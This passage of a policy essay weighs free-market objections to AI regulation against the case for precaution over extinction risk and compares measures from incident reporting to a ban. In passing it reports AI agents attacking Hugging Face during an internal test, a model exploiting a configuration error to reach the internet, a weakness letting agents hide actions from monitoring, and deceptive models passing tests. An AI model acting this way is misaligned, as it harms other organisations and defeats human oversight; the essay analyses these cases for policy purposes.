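The objection is much weaker against smaller measures. A government doesn't need to watch every scientist in the world to make companies in its own country test their models. Thierer directs most of his criticism at surveillance, one of five controls Bostrom lists. He sees more merit in three of the others, at least for killer robots: restricting access to key materials, deterring wrongdoers, and assessing risks more carefully.

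Thierer doubted that restricting materials would work for AI, partly because people could do AI research at home on ordinary computers. This no longer describes frontier AI well, if it ever did. Townhall's *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race* (2026), a conservative commentary that opposes a slowdown, puts spending on data centers at $700 billion in 2026. Projects of that size are hard to hide. Thierer's doubt is more justified for finished models, which people can copy. According to the same commentary, models that anyone can download already handle more than a third of business use.

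Thierer also holds the two sides to different standards. He wants to reserve the word "existential" for threats to humanity's survival and warns against "threat inflation", but he says that blocking innovation will create "significant existential risks" by depriving society of technologies that could make it safer. In the 2022 essay he writes that critics of AI must prove their case rather than merely hypothesize a risk, but the lifesaving technologies that regulation might prevent are also hypothetical. He has better evidence about surveillance, because repressive governments have existed, though none has governed the whole world.

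Thierer's main historical example is Bertrand Russell, who predicted in 1951 that human life might end before the century did unless the world united under one government. No world government emerged, and people survived. The example shows that a brilliant person can be too confident in predicting catastrophe. It is weaker evidence that the danger was small, because if humanity had died out, no one would be here to look back on the prediction. Governments also acted to limit nuclear weapons, and Thierer himself partly credits international agreements for the fall in warheads from over 63,000 in the 1980s to under 14,000.

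### Whether the danger is too unlikely or too far off

The economist Tyler Cowen of George Mason University is more directly skeptical that AI will cause extinction. He has "never been convinced that AI will rise up and destroy the world", according to *Tyler Cowen*, a Stanford blog post about an interview with him. According to EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he complained on that podcast that people who fear extinction need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to give up freedom and empower the state to reduce a risk that is "far from certain".

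The first complaint is a fair demand for plausibility, which Sunstein and Gardiner also require. If the second complaint is only about uncertainty, it is too broad, because it would also count against buying fire insurance. If Cowen means that the freedom people would lose is worth more than the reduction in risk, he is making a cost-benefit argument, and he should reach different answers for a ban and a reporting rule.

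Cowen accepts that AI will change a great deal. In a 2023 essay reprinted in The Free Press' *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, he writes that most living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", protected by American power and by the absence of radical technological change. If so, the last few decades aren't much of a guide to what comes next. That is a reason to doubt both detailed predictions of doom and the assumption that things will turn out well because they usually have.

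In *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objects that Cowen uses the difficulty of predicting long-term effects to dismiss technical arguments about immediate ones. Engineers can say that a particular reactor design might melt down without knowing how nuclear power will change society. The commenter is optimistic about AI and rejects the view that doom is nearly inevitable, so the objection doesn't come only from pessimists. The comparison assumes that people understand AI systems about as well as engineers understand reactors, which they don't. But anyone who dismisses a specific way that AI could go wrong still has to explain why it wouldn't happen.

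Other critics argue from the behavior of people worried about AI. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) documents extreme statements about AI and treats them as part of a "technopanic", an intense public reaction to a new technology. Evidence of panic is a good reason to check alarming claims more carefully, but it does little to show whether they are true, since people also panic about real dangers.

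In *America's AI Regulation Should Be Rooted in Free Enterprise Principles*, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) argues that people who don't think super-advanced AI is on the horizon can treat AI companies in a more "normal" fashion. He cites a survey in which five out of six AI technologists didn't expect it soon. Suppose, very crudely, that the remaining one in six means a one-in-six chance of it arriving soon, and that such an AI would have a 1 percent chance of causing extinction. The combined chance is one in 600. In the earlier example, that was enough to justify the $10 billion precaution but not the $10 trillion one.

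Instapundit reposted part of his article, and a blogger there added that rules written in a panic are even worse than other rules. This is an argument for writing some rules before a panic, when people have time to think.

### Howell's argument from uncertainty

Bronwyn Howell of AEI thinks uncertainty weakens the case for regulating AI in advance, whereas Sunstein thinks missing probabilities can strengthen the case for precaution against a catastrophe. Howell first made her argument in AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), which compares AI rules with drug approval. Regulators can test a drug because they know roughly who will take it and what might go wrong. They can't do the same for a general-purpose AI model, which people will use in ways nobody has listed. Howell concludes that risk-based regulation can't prevent harms that nobody can foresee. She prefers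 rules for particular uses, along with insurance and other ways to compensate people after something goes wrong.

She adds in an interview, *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024), that a badly aimed rule can make people feel safer than they are. Her example is the old rule that a man carrying a flag had to walk in front of a car. The rule was based on the danger of runaway horses, and pedestrians learned from it to watch the man instead of the car. A government that tests AI models only for the dangers it already knows about could make the same mistake.

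This is a good argument about what Sunstein would call ignorance, where people can't name the harm, but it works less well for extinction, because people have named that harm and described several routes to it. They may have missed others, but a test for known routes could still be useful. Howell mentions fears for human survival in her report but offers no separate remedy for them, even though insurance and compensation can't help if everyone is dead.

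In the interview, Pethokoukis and Howell also take comfort from the number of AI incidents. Researchers at Stanford counted 123 in 2023, which Howell calls an infinitesimal share of all the times people used AI. The count is reassuring about everyday harms, but it is weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose you think AI is equally likely to carry a 1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe or no risk. A year without a catastrophe should lower your probability that the risk exists only from 50 percent to 49.7 percent.

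Howell argues that developers have their own reasons to be careful, because releasing something harmful isn't in their interest. That is true of products, but a model can also do damage before its release, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Leaving mistakes to the courts

The most common free-market alternative to regulation is to let people build AI and sue them if it hurts someone. Ronald Bailey, Reason's science correspondent, defends this approach in *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*. He attacks a Hawaii bill that would require developers to prove that AI is safe and would require regulation of any "substantial possible risk", even if the evidence is speculative.

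The Hawaii bill shows that legislators sometimes propose the strong precautionary principle, which Sunstein's critics called a straw man when he described it in similar terms. Bailey is right that a developer could hardly ever meet such a standard. But he treats this version as the whole principle, which he sums up as "Never do anything for the first time". He quotes Wildavsky in support and doesn't mention an exception for catastrophes, although Wildavsky was willing to guard against the most dangerous evils.

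Bailey thinks product liability and other existing laws cover most uses of AI. He also quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who compares a model to a word processor, whose maker can't ensure that nobody will misuse it. The comparison is reasonable for misuse but doesn't cover loss of control, since a word processor can't break into another company's computers without anyone telling it to.

Howard also warns that if the makers of general-purpose tools were liable for such misuse, only big companies with many lawyers could afford to make them. This warning is hard to reconcile with Bailey's reliance on liability. Bailey could reply that the law should punish people who misuse AI and hold developers responsible only for defects. That would be consistent, but developers would then have less reason to make their models hard to misuse.

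Even strict liability deters a company only up to what it can pay. Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion and has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that kills 200,000 people. At $10 million per life, the damage would be $2 trillion. The expected damage is $20 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $10 billion. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only half as much on prevention as the danger warrants. If the accident killed everyone, the damage would be $80,000 trillion at the same value per life, and the company would bear at most 1/80,000 of the expected damage.

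So liability works well for most of the harms that free-market critics discuss but poorly for those in Sunstein's exception. A company's owners and staff have a strong motive to avoid extinction because they would die too, but that motive doesn't come from the courts and won't help if they underestimate the danger.

### Critics who accept some rules

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, shares the preference for light regulation but thinks AI needs some. He wrote *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* in response to Anthropic's announcement that its model Mythos was too good at hacking for general release. Anthropic claimed that Mythos could knock out software used by power plants, banks and armed forces. Ball notes that the companies working with Anthropic to fix the software's weaknesses, including Apple and Microsoft, seemed to believe this,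 as did the American government, which called an urgent meeting of bank leaders.

Ball rejects government ownership of AI companies because it would make them less dynamic. He also rejects a licensing agency like the one that approves drugs, because AI poses too many kinds of risk for one agency to handle and because political pressure could distort its decisions. But he doesn't think governments can treat AI as they treated the internet, since "AI really is different". He wants the private sector to do much of the work of checking companies' safety claims.

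Ball was willing to act on evidence of what Mythos could do, although it hadn't shut down a power plant when he wrote this. Such evidence is close to the evidence of "concrete potential harm" that Thierer asked for in his 2017 talk on permissionless innovation. A large cyberattack by such a model would be tangible and could happen soon, so it comes much closer than extinction to passing Thierer's test.

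Ball doubts that AI will cause extinction. He points out that researchers have made more progress on alignment than many of them expected. He also argues that knowledge is scattered so unevenly around the world that even a very intelligent system would lack much of the information it needs. Free-market economists have long made a similar argument against central planning. The knowledge argument is a good reason to doubt that an AI could easily run the world, but a weaker reason to doubt that one could do terrible damage, because running an electricity grid takes much more knowledge than breaking it. In *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, an admirer of Ball's newsletter argues that Ball gets the question of extinction "seriously wrong".

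Thierer also supports some safeguards, including professional standards, audits and whistleblower procedures. He suggests an international body that could develop voluntary best practices and perhaps help enforce them. His disagreement with Ball is therefore partly about how much governments should require by law.

The table sorts the critics by the argument each relies on most. Where a critic doesn't state an exception, the second column gives the closest equivalent in their argument.

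| Critic | Exception | Main argument about AI | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thierer | Harms that meet his list of conditions | Regulation would fail or make things worse | Rivalry between countries; the dangers of surveillance |
| Cowen, on EconTalk | None stated; wants a more convincing case | Too uncertain to justify giving the state more power | Gaps in the case for doom |
| Pethokoukis | Implied if super-advanced AI is near | Not immediate | A survey of AI technologists |
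| Howell | None stated | Impossible to assess in advance | The variety of uses; few recorded incidents |
| Bailey, in Reason | None stated | Correctable through trial and error and existing law | Wildavsky's theory; product liability |
| Ball | Serious dangers that a model's abilities make credible | Extinction is doubtful, but other dangers justify light rules | Mythos's hacking ability; limits on what any system can know |

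The argument that regulation makes things worse holds up best, though mainly against drastic measures. The argument that mistakes can be corrected is weakest when applied to extinction. Cowen's doubts about whether an AI catastrophe is plausible are the most relevant to Sunstein's exception. But to exclude AI from that exception, he would have to show that the routes to catastrophe aren't credible, and uncertainty alone doesn't show that.

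### Whether the incidents of 2026 changed anyone's mind

In June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, Reason published *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026), whose headline was as hostile to regulation as Bailey had been. The attack doesn't seem to have changed the terms of the argument much. On August 14, the R Street Institute announced *AI Governance and Open Models*, a podcast discussion between Thierer and two other analysts. The topics included whether existing law and liability could deal with AI's harms without giving governments control over which models companies release, and whether such control would help China.

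Hugging Face survived the attack and knows who carried it out, so courts can handle this kind of harm. The attack therefore gave free-market critics no strong reason to abandon liability, and those who think liability works for ordinary accidents can see it as confirmation.

The clearest concession came in September from David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers. After Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, Sacks told them to go ahead, according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He said he supported their decision "to be responsible" if their unreleased models were scary enough to justify slowing down. He added that, after the Hugging Face attack, giving up some power for reliability was good business. But he objected to a government approval process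 and to any suspension of antitrust law, and he suspected the companies of wanting rules that would hold back their competitors.

Sacks therefore accepts precaution as long as companies choose it. His argument depends on his claim that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies at the frontier. If they are, they can slow down without losing much. But the same Townhall article calls AI one of the most competitive sectors in America, and Townhall's October commentary celebrates that AI won't be a two-company race. In a competitive market, a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to one that doesn't. Sacks also says the easiest way not to build superintelligence is for the two companies to agree not to build it. Antitrust law might well forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back a product, so the companies' request for an exemption isn't obviously a pretense.

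His challenge to the companies is still a good one. People who say a model might kill everyone have a strong reason to stop building it, whether or not the government makes them. They can answer that stopping alone would only let a less careful company take the lead. That answer is consistent, but it can justify almost anything a company wants to do, and it is less convincing when the company is also preparing to sell shares at a trillion-dollar valuation.

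Townhall's October commentary attributes calls for stricter regulation to "misperceptions" about the Hugging Face attack and says governments can hold companies accountable with their existing powers. It welcomes the White House accord of late September, in which companies pledged internal controls and voluntary outside audits. Audits are a precaution, so the commentary accepts some checking before anyone is hurt, even though it opposes a slowdown.

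The Cato Institute's position in November was similarly mild. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) warns against "heavy-handed" legislation but favors light regulation that addresses "core concerns" without sacrificing innovation, partly because any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. Londono still calls for Congress to pass something, which leaves more room for agreement with people who fear extinction than Bailey's article did.

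## Which precautions on frontier AI the exception would permit

A critic who accepts that human extinction from AI is a severe, irreversible and credible danger has agreed only that some precaution is justified. Each measure must still meet Sunstein's qualifications about its cost, who bears that cost, and the dangers the measure creates. Requiring companies to report accidents and banning AI research both address the same danger, but one can pass these tests while the other fails.

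His requirement to use the least costly measure that works also affects how officials should count benefits. Suppose a few cheap rules would remove a tenth of the risk and a ban would remove half. Because the rules would remove the first tenth for much less, the ban's supporters have to justify its extra cost by the additional four-tenths it would remove.

### From reporting rules to a ban

The table lists eight measures, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive. The last column follows Sunstein's view that more burdensome measures need stronger evidence, and Randall's view that weaker evidence is enough for a measure that would itself produce more evidence. The entries are judgments, since nobody has measured how much any of these measures would reduce the risk of extinction.

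| Measure | How it might reduce the risk | Main cost | How easily governments can undo it | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Officials learn of failures while they are small | Staff time | Easily | A credible route to catastrophe |
| Transparency | Outsiders can check a company's safety plan | Staff time; some lost secrets | Easily, though nobody can unpublish a secret | The same |
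| Security standards | Thieves can't take a model that its developer is holding back | Equipment; slower work | Easily | Signs that models are dangerous enough to be worth stealing |
| Independent evaluation and audit | Someone without a stake looks for dangerous behavior | Fees; some delay | Fairly easily | Signs that companies miss problems |
| Liability | Companies that pay for harm take more care | Lawsuits; useful products withheld | Slowly, through courts and legislatures | Signs that more care would prevent harm |
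| Licensing | Officials can refuse a dangerous model in advance | Delay; fewer competitors | With difficulty | Tests that can tell safe models from unsafe ones |
| Conditional pause | Work stops after a warning until someone fixes the cause | Delayed benefits; a smaller lead over rivals | Easily, if it has a clear end | A specific warning sign |
| Indefinite ban | Nobody builds more capable systems | Most of what advanced AI could do | They can lift it, but not recover the lost years | A fairly high probability, and reason to think the ban would hold |

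More expensive precautions are mostly more permanent too, but a conditional pause probably costs more per week than licensing and is less permanent. A pause can end as soon as engineers fix the problem, whereas a licensing agency acquires staff and a budget, and companies that already have licenses benefit from keeping newcomers out. Someone unsure how dangerous AI is might therefore prefer an occasional pause to a permanent licensing system, even though a pause sounds more drastic.

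### Reporting rules and published safety plans

Most laws governments have passed so far are near the top of the table. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and applies its heaviest duties only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

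Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) adds that every three months these larger companies must give the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This may be the most useful duty for preventing extinction, because a system could escape its developer's control before the public uses it. The attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test.

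Reporting works only if a company recognizes an incident. New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that make it reasonable to think so. OpenAI took a week to connect the attack with its own agents, and its staff had missed earlier warnings that might never have triggered the deadline. The fines are also small, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above New York's revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, so bad publicity is probably the stronger incentive.

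The direct cost of reporting seems to be tiny. In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI say that a federal reporting rule proposed under President Biden and later abandoned would essentially have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. This description leaves out the work of collecting the information, but the companies didn't object to the basic idea.

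Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the trade group's much larger estimate, that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate relies on the group's own assumptions and covers state AI laws of every kind, of which legislatures enacted 131 in 2025. It is very weak evidence of what a few of the world's richest companies would pay to report accidents.

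These rules are controversial even though they cost little. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), a Utah bill that would have required public safety plans and incident reports passed a state House committee without dissent. The White House then said it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the state Senate. The administration wants a single national standard, and the industry complains that differing state rules are especially hard on small businesses. That complaint has little force against frontier laws whose main duties start at $500 million in revenue, though matching deadlines would still save companies some trouble.

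Congress may write a national standard in 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a rewrite of the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would expand incident reporting and leave stricter state laws in place. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, the process that most worries people who fear a sudden takeover. An earlier federal proposal would have frozen state AI laws for three years. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that the sponsor of the Utah bill objected, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Freezing state laws before any federal law exists gives up the option of state regulation without gaining anything in return.

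The European Union asks for more through its AI Act, which imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and a code of practice that describes how to meet them. A company following the code writes a safety framework and a separate report on how each model complies with it, and sometimes sends these to a regulator. Under the Act's timetable, the duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaking them a year later. The code invokes the precautionary principle, but Winter and Bullock point out that the EU's version involves weighing the costs of regulating against the costs of failing to regulate. A critic like Sunstein would have little objection to that version.

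These laws rely on fixed thresholds, which go out of date. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. A few months after the governor vetoed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. New York's threshold of 10²⁶ operations could fail in the same way if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update the definition, which is faster than passing a new law but gives unelected officials more power.

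### Security and outside checks

Most of the stronger measures need security standards to work, because a company's decision to pause or hold back a dangerous model doesn't stop anyone who has stolen it. Winter and Bullock want the American government to write voluntary standards and make them a condition of federal contracts, as the Defense Department already does for cybersecurity. New York will require large developers to publish how they protect unreleased models. That is cheaper, but a company can comply by publishing a poor plan.

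Some of the best evidence that independent evaluation is worth paying for comes from its own results. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has since patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes, and an evaluation is incomplete if the evaluator can't do so.

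Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, will require independent audits of whether developers comply with its safety rules. The White House accord of September 2026 also includes audits, but companies can abandon them without penalty. Under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team to test them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the auditors' reports. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the accord doesn't name the auditors, set standards for what they must test, or put any agency in charge.

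The accord is the easiest of these measures to undo, since a company only has to stop complying. Being easy to undo is no advantage when the danger is that competition will tempt companies to cut corners. The accord may still be useful as a trial, because auditors and companies can learn how to do this work before legislators make it compulsory.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that in June President Trump had already ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. He also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4, which is supposed to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

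### Liability and licensing

Liability does little to deter companies from risking extinction, but it can make them more careful about smaller accidents, and some of the failures that cause those might also cause larger ones. A developer that must pay when its agents break into another business has a reason to contain them better. Liability also requires less foresight from officials than the other measures, since a court acts only after it knows what went wrong. Winter and Bullock doubt that existing law gives AI companies the right incentives and want legislatures to start reforming it.

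The strictest form of licensing would let a company develop only systems it has already proved safe. Like the Wingspread rule, this puts the burden of proof on the developer. Nobody has a theory of AI behavior good enough to supply such proof, so in practice the license would be a ban. A milder license would require a model to pass particular tests, such as refusing to help design a pathogen. Officials could apply that rule, but a deceptive model might pass the tests, and the license might then lead people to trust it too much.

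A power to stop releases would be milder still. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Companies could release a model unless officials had grounds to stop it, so the burden of proof would stay with the government. But this power wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI hadn't deployed the agents that carried it out.

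### Pauses

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. Training resumed on October 1, after a suspension that Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts at 11 days. Anthropic said in late August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Both pauses were voluntary, and the companies did not need anyone's permission to resume.

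During its pause, OpenAI moved its training into environments without internet access and set teams of AI agents to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed, so the objection that a pause teaches people nothing doesn't apply in this case. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have finished their safety training. This is a good reason to put precautions on training as well as on the finished product.

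A pause like this also sacrifices little. On the rough estimate based on Jones's figures, a one-year delay has to lower the chance of extinction by half a percentage point to be worthwhile, so an 11-day delay has to lower it by only about 0.015 points. The actual loss was probably even smaller because only one company stopped, and the benefit may have been smaller for the same reason.

The main problem is that OpenAI itself judged that its new defenses were good enough, while it had customers waiting and competitors still at work. A conditional pause would be more credible if someone outside the company set the conditions in advance and could check whether the company had met them. For example, a rule might stop training when an agent escapes its test environment, and let training resume when an independent evaluator has tried and failed to repeat the escape. The laws in California, New York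 and Illinois don't seem to do this, since they mainly require companies to report, publish and submit to audits.

### Radical optionality

To use stronger measures sensibly, governments need reliable information about the technology and people who understand it. *Radical Optionality* proposes a program for acquiring both before an emergency. Winter and Bullock assume that governments will eventually have to oversee AI that could transform the world economy, and that competent oversight takes years to build. They therefore want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate well later. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*, describes this as investing now in tools that governments might need in a future crisis.

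Many of the tools are the cheap measures already described: reports to government, published safety plans, whistleblower protection, security standards and outside testing. Winter and Bullock also want governments to hire far more experts, perhaps including a reserve of private-company staff who could advise in an emergency. They favor "if-then" rules, which take effect only when something specified in advance happens, and a conditional pause could be one.

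Winter and Bullock don't rely on the catastrophe exception to justify this program, so a critic who rejects the exception altogether could still support it. They call the argument for special caution about catastrophic harm "theoretically sound", but they don't think it has obvious implications for AI, because AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic.

The program is "radical" because of how much Winter and Bullock would spend on it. They argue that governments should accept almost any financial cost, since even a 5 percent chance of helping with the most important invention in history would justify the money a thousand times over. Whether it would depends on how much the program helps. Suppose a $10 billion program has a 5 percent chance of removing a thousandth of the extinction risk, and extinction would be a loss of $8,000 trillion. The program then breaks even only if the chance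 of extinction is at least 2.5 percent. Winter and Bullock also count the benefits of AI going well, which would lower that figure, but even very large stakes would not justify every program.

Governments may misuse the capacity they build, or use it too early because they have it. Winter and Bullock reply that collecting information and hiring experts don't lend themselves to abuse, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. Because of this danger, they leave broader emergency powers out of their program. As an example of misuse, they cite the American Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appears to have used powers meant for foreign enemies and wartime to punish the company for its position in contract negotiations. They add that a government might need those same powers in a real emergency.

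Leaving out emergency powers makes the program safer, but Winter and Bullock acknowledge that a loss-of-control scenario would require quick and decisive executive action. A government that followed their advice might know a great deal about a runaway system and have no legal power to stop it in time. If-then rules could partly solve this problem, because a legislature could decide beforehand which power the trigger would activate, how long it would last, and who could end it.

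New capacity may also become permanent. Winter and Bullock warn that regulation is harder to reverse than people expect, and the same is presumably true of agencies. If AI stopped improving, most of these measures would be redundant, but the officials running them would have a strong incentive to find themselves new tasks.

So far, though, AI rules have been easier to remove than this worry implies. The federal reporting rule ended after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports a privacy group's complaint that the new version drops important testing requirements. A law could also expire unless legislators renew it, but Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023, so such a law might lapse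 through inaction when people need it.

### Rivals and concentrated power

The two main dangers of taking precautions are that a careful country loses ground to a careless one and that the precautions put too much power in too few hands. Winter and Bullock, like Thierer, expect rival countries to keep developing AI whatever democracies do. How much ground a careful country would lose depends on the precaution. Reporting an incident takes away almost none of a company's lead. A country a year ahead of its rivals would lose about 3 percent of that lead in an 11-day pause, but would eventually lose all of it under an indefinite ban.

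A country can try to slow its rivals instead of speeding up. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the American government had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Members of both parties now want to restrict such sales. The approvals are hard to reconcile with the argument that competition from China leaves no time for safety rules.

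Losing a war to a country with better AI could be a catastrophe in Sunstein's sense, unlike losing a market to a foreign company. A government that used AI to make itself impossible to remove could also be one. Licensing raises the risk of such a government because it tends to leave a few approved companies in charge of AI, and a ban raises it if the governments enforcing it make exceptions for their own armed forces. Incident reporting hardly affects the risk of either catastrophe. These risks aren't a conclusive argument against stronger measures, since leaving AI to a few companies with no rules also concentrates power.

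### Incident reporting and a ban, condition by condition

The next table shows how Sunstein's version of the exception applies to two precautions: a requirement that companies report serious incidents, and an indefinite worldwide ban on building more capable AI.

| Condition | Incident reporting | Indefinite ban |
|---|---|---|
| Severe and irreversible harm | Met by extinction | Met by extinction |
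| Credible route to the harm | A moderately well-supported one is enough | Needs much better support, because the burden is heavy |
| Probability | Low or unknown is enough | Should be demonstrable and not too low |
| No catastrophe of its own | Nobody has described one | War over enforcement; a secret project by a careless state |
| Least costly measure that works | Close to the cheapest available | Only if milder measures would fail |
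| Who bears the burden | A few large companies | Everyone, including patients waiting for treatments |
| Bearable cost | Clearly | Depends heavily on the assumptions |

Extinction meets the first condition whichever precaution a government chooses, so precautions have to be compared on the other conditions. Neither reporting nor a ban would pass under Thierer's strictest wording, though his support for audits suggests that he would object less to reporting.

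Suppose incident reporting costs $100 million over ten years and removes only a thousandth of the risk of extinction. If extinction would mean a loss of $8,000 trillion, the rule breaks even when the chance of extinction is 1 in 80,000. If reporting removes only one part in 100,000 of the risk, the rule breaks even at 1 in 800. The superforecasters' median estimate in 2022 was 0.38 percent, or about 1 in 260, so even they should favor the rule if reporting achieves only the smaller reduction. The rule would cost more than it is worth only if the risk were much lower than that or the reports had almost no effect on it.

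Suppose that AI would raise the world's growth rate by one percentage point for 30 years, and that a ban would prevent this. The loss would be about 1 percent of a year's output in the first year, 2 percent in the second, and so on up to 30 percent, for a total of 4.65 years of output. With world output at $120 trillion a year, the ban would cost roughly $560 trillion, before counting any lives that AI would have saved. The table gives the chance of extinction at which the ban would break even.

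| Share of the risk the ban removes | At $1 million per life | At $10 million per life |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 7.8 percent | 0.78 percent |
| 50 percent | 14 percent | 1.4 percent |
| 10 percent | 70 percent | 7 percent |

Cost alone doesn't rule out a ban. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent and values each life at $10 million should think a ban worthwhile if it would remove half the risk. They should reject it if they instead value each life at $1 million, or if it would remove only a tenth of the risk because the most dangerous developers would ignore it. If AI would speed up growth more than assumed, a ban would have to remove more risk to be worthwhile, and the growth assumption is at least as uncertain as the others.

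The more dangerous a ban is to enforce, the more it must reduce extinction risk to be justified. If enforcement carried a 1 percent chance of a nuclear war that killed two billion people, the expected toll would be 20 million deaths, the same as from a quarter of a percentage point of extinction risk. The ban would have to lower extinction risk by more than that before it offset any of its economic cost. A treaty that countries could verify without threatening each other would be much less dangerous, but Thierer has good reason to doubt that every major power would sign one.

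People who think extinction is more likely than not can accept nearly all of this arithmetic and still favor a ban. But they would have to show that milder measures wouldn't be enough, which is hard to judge while governments have barely tried them. A conditional pause could achieve some of what a ban would. If every attempt to resume training set off another alarm, the pause would last as long as the danger did, and officials would need fresh evidence each time they extended it.
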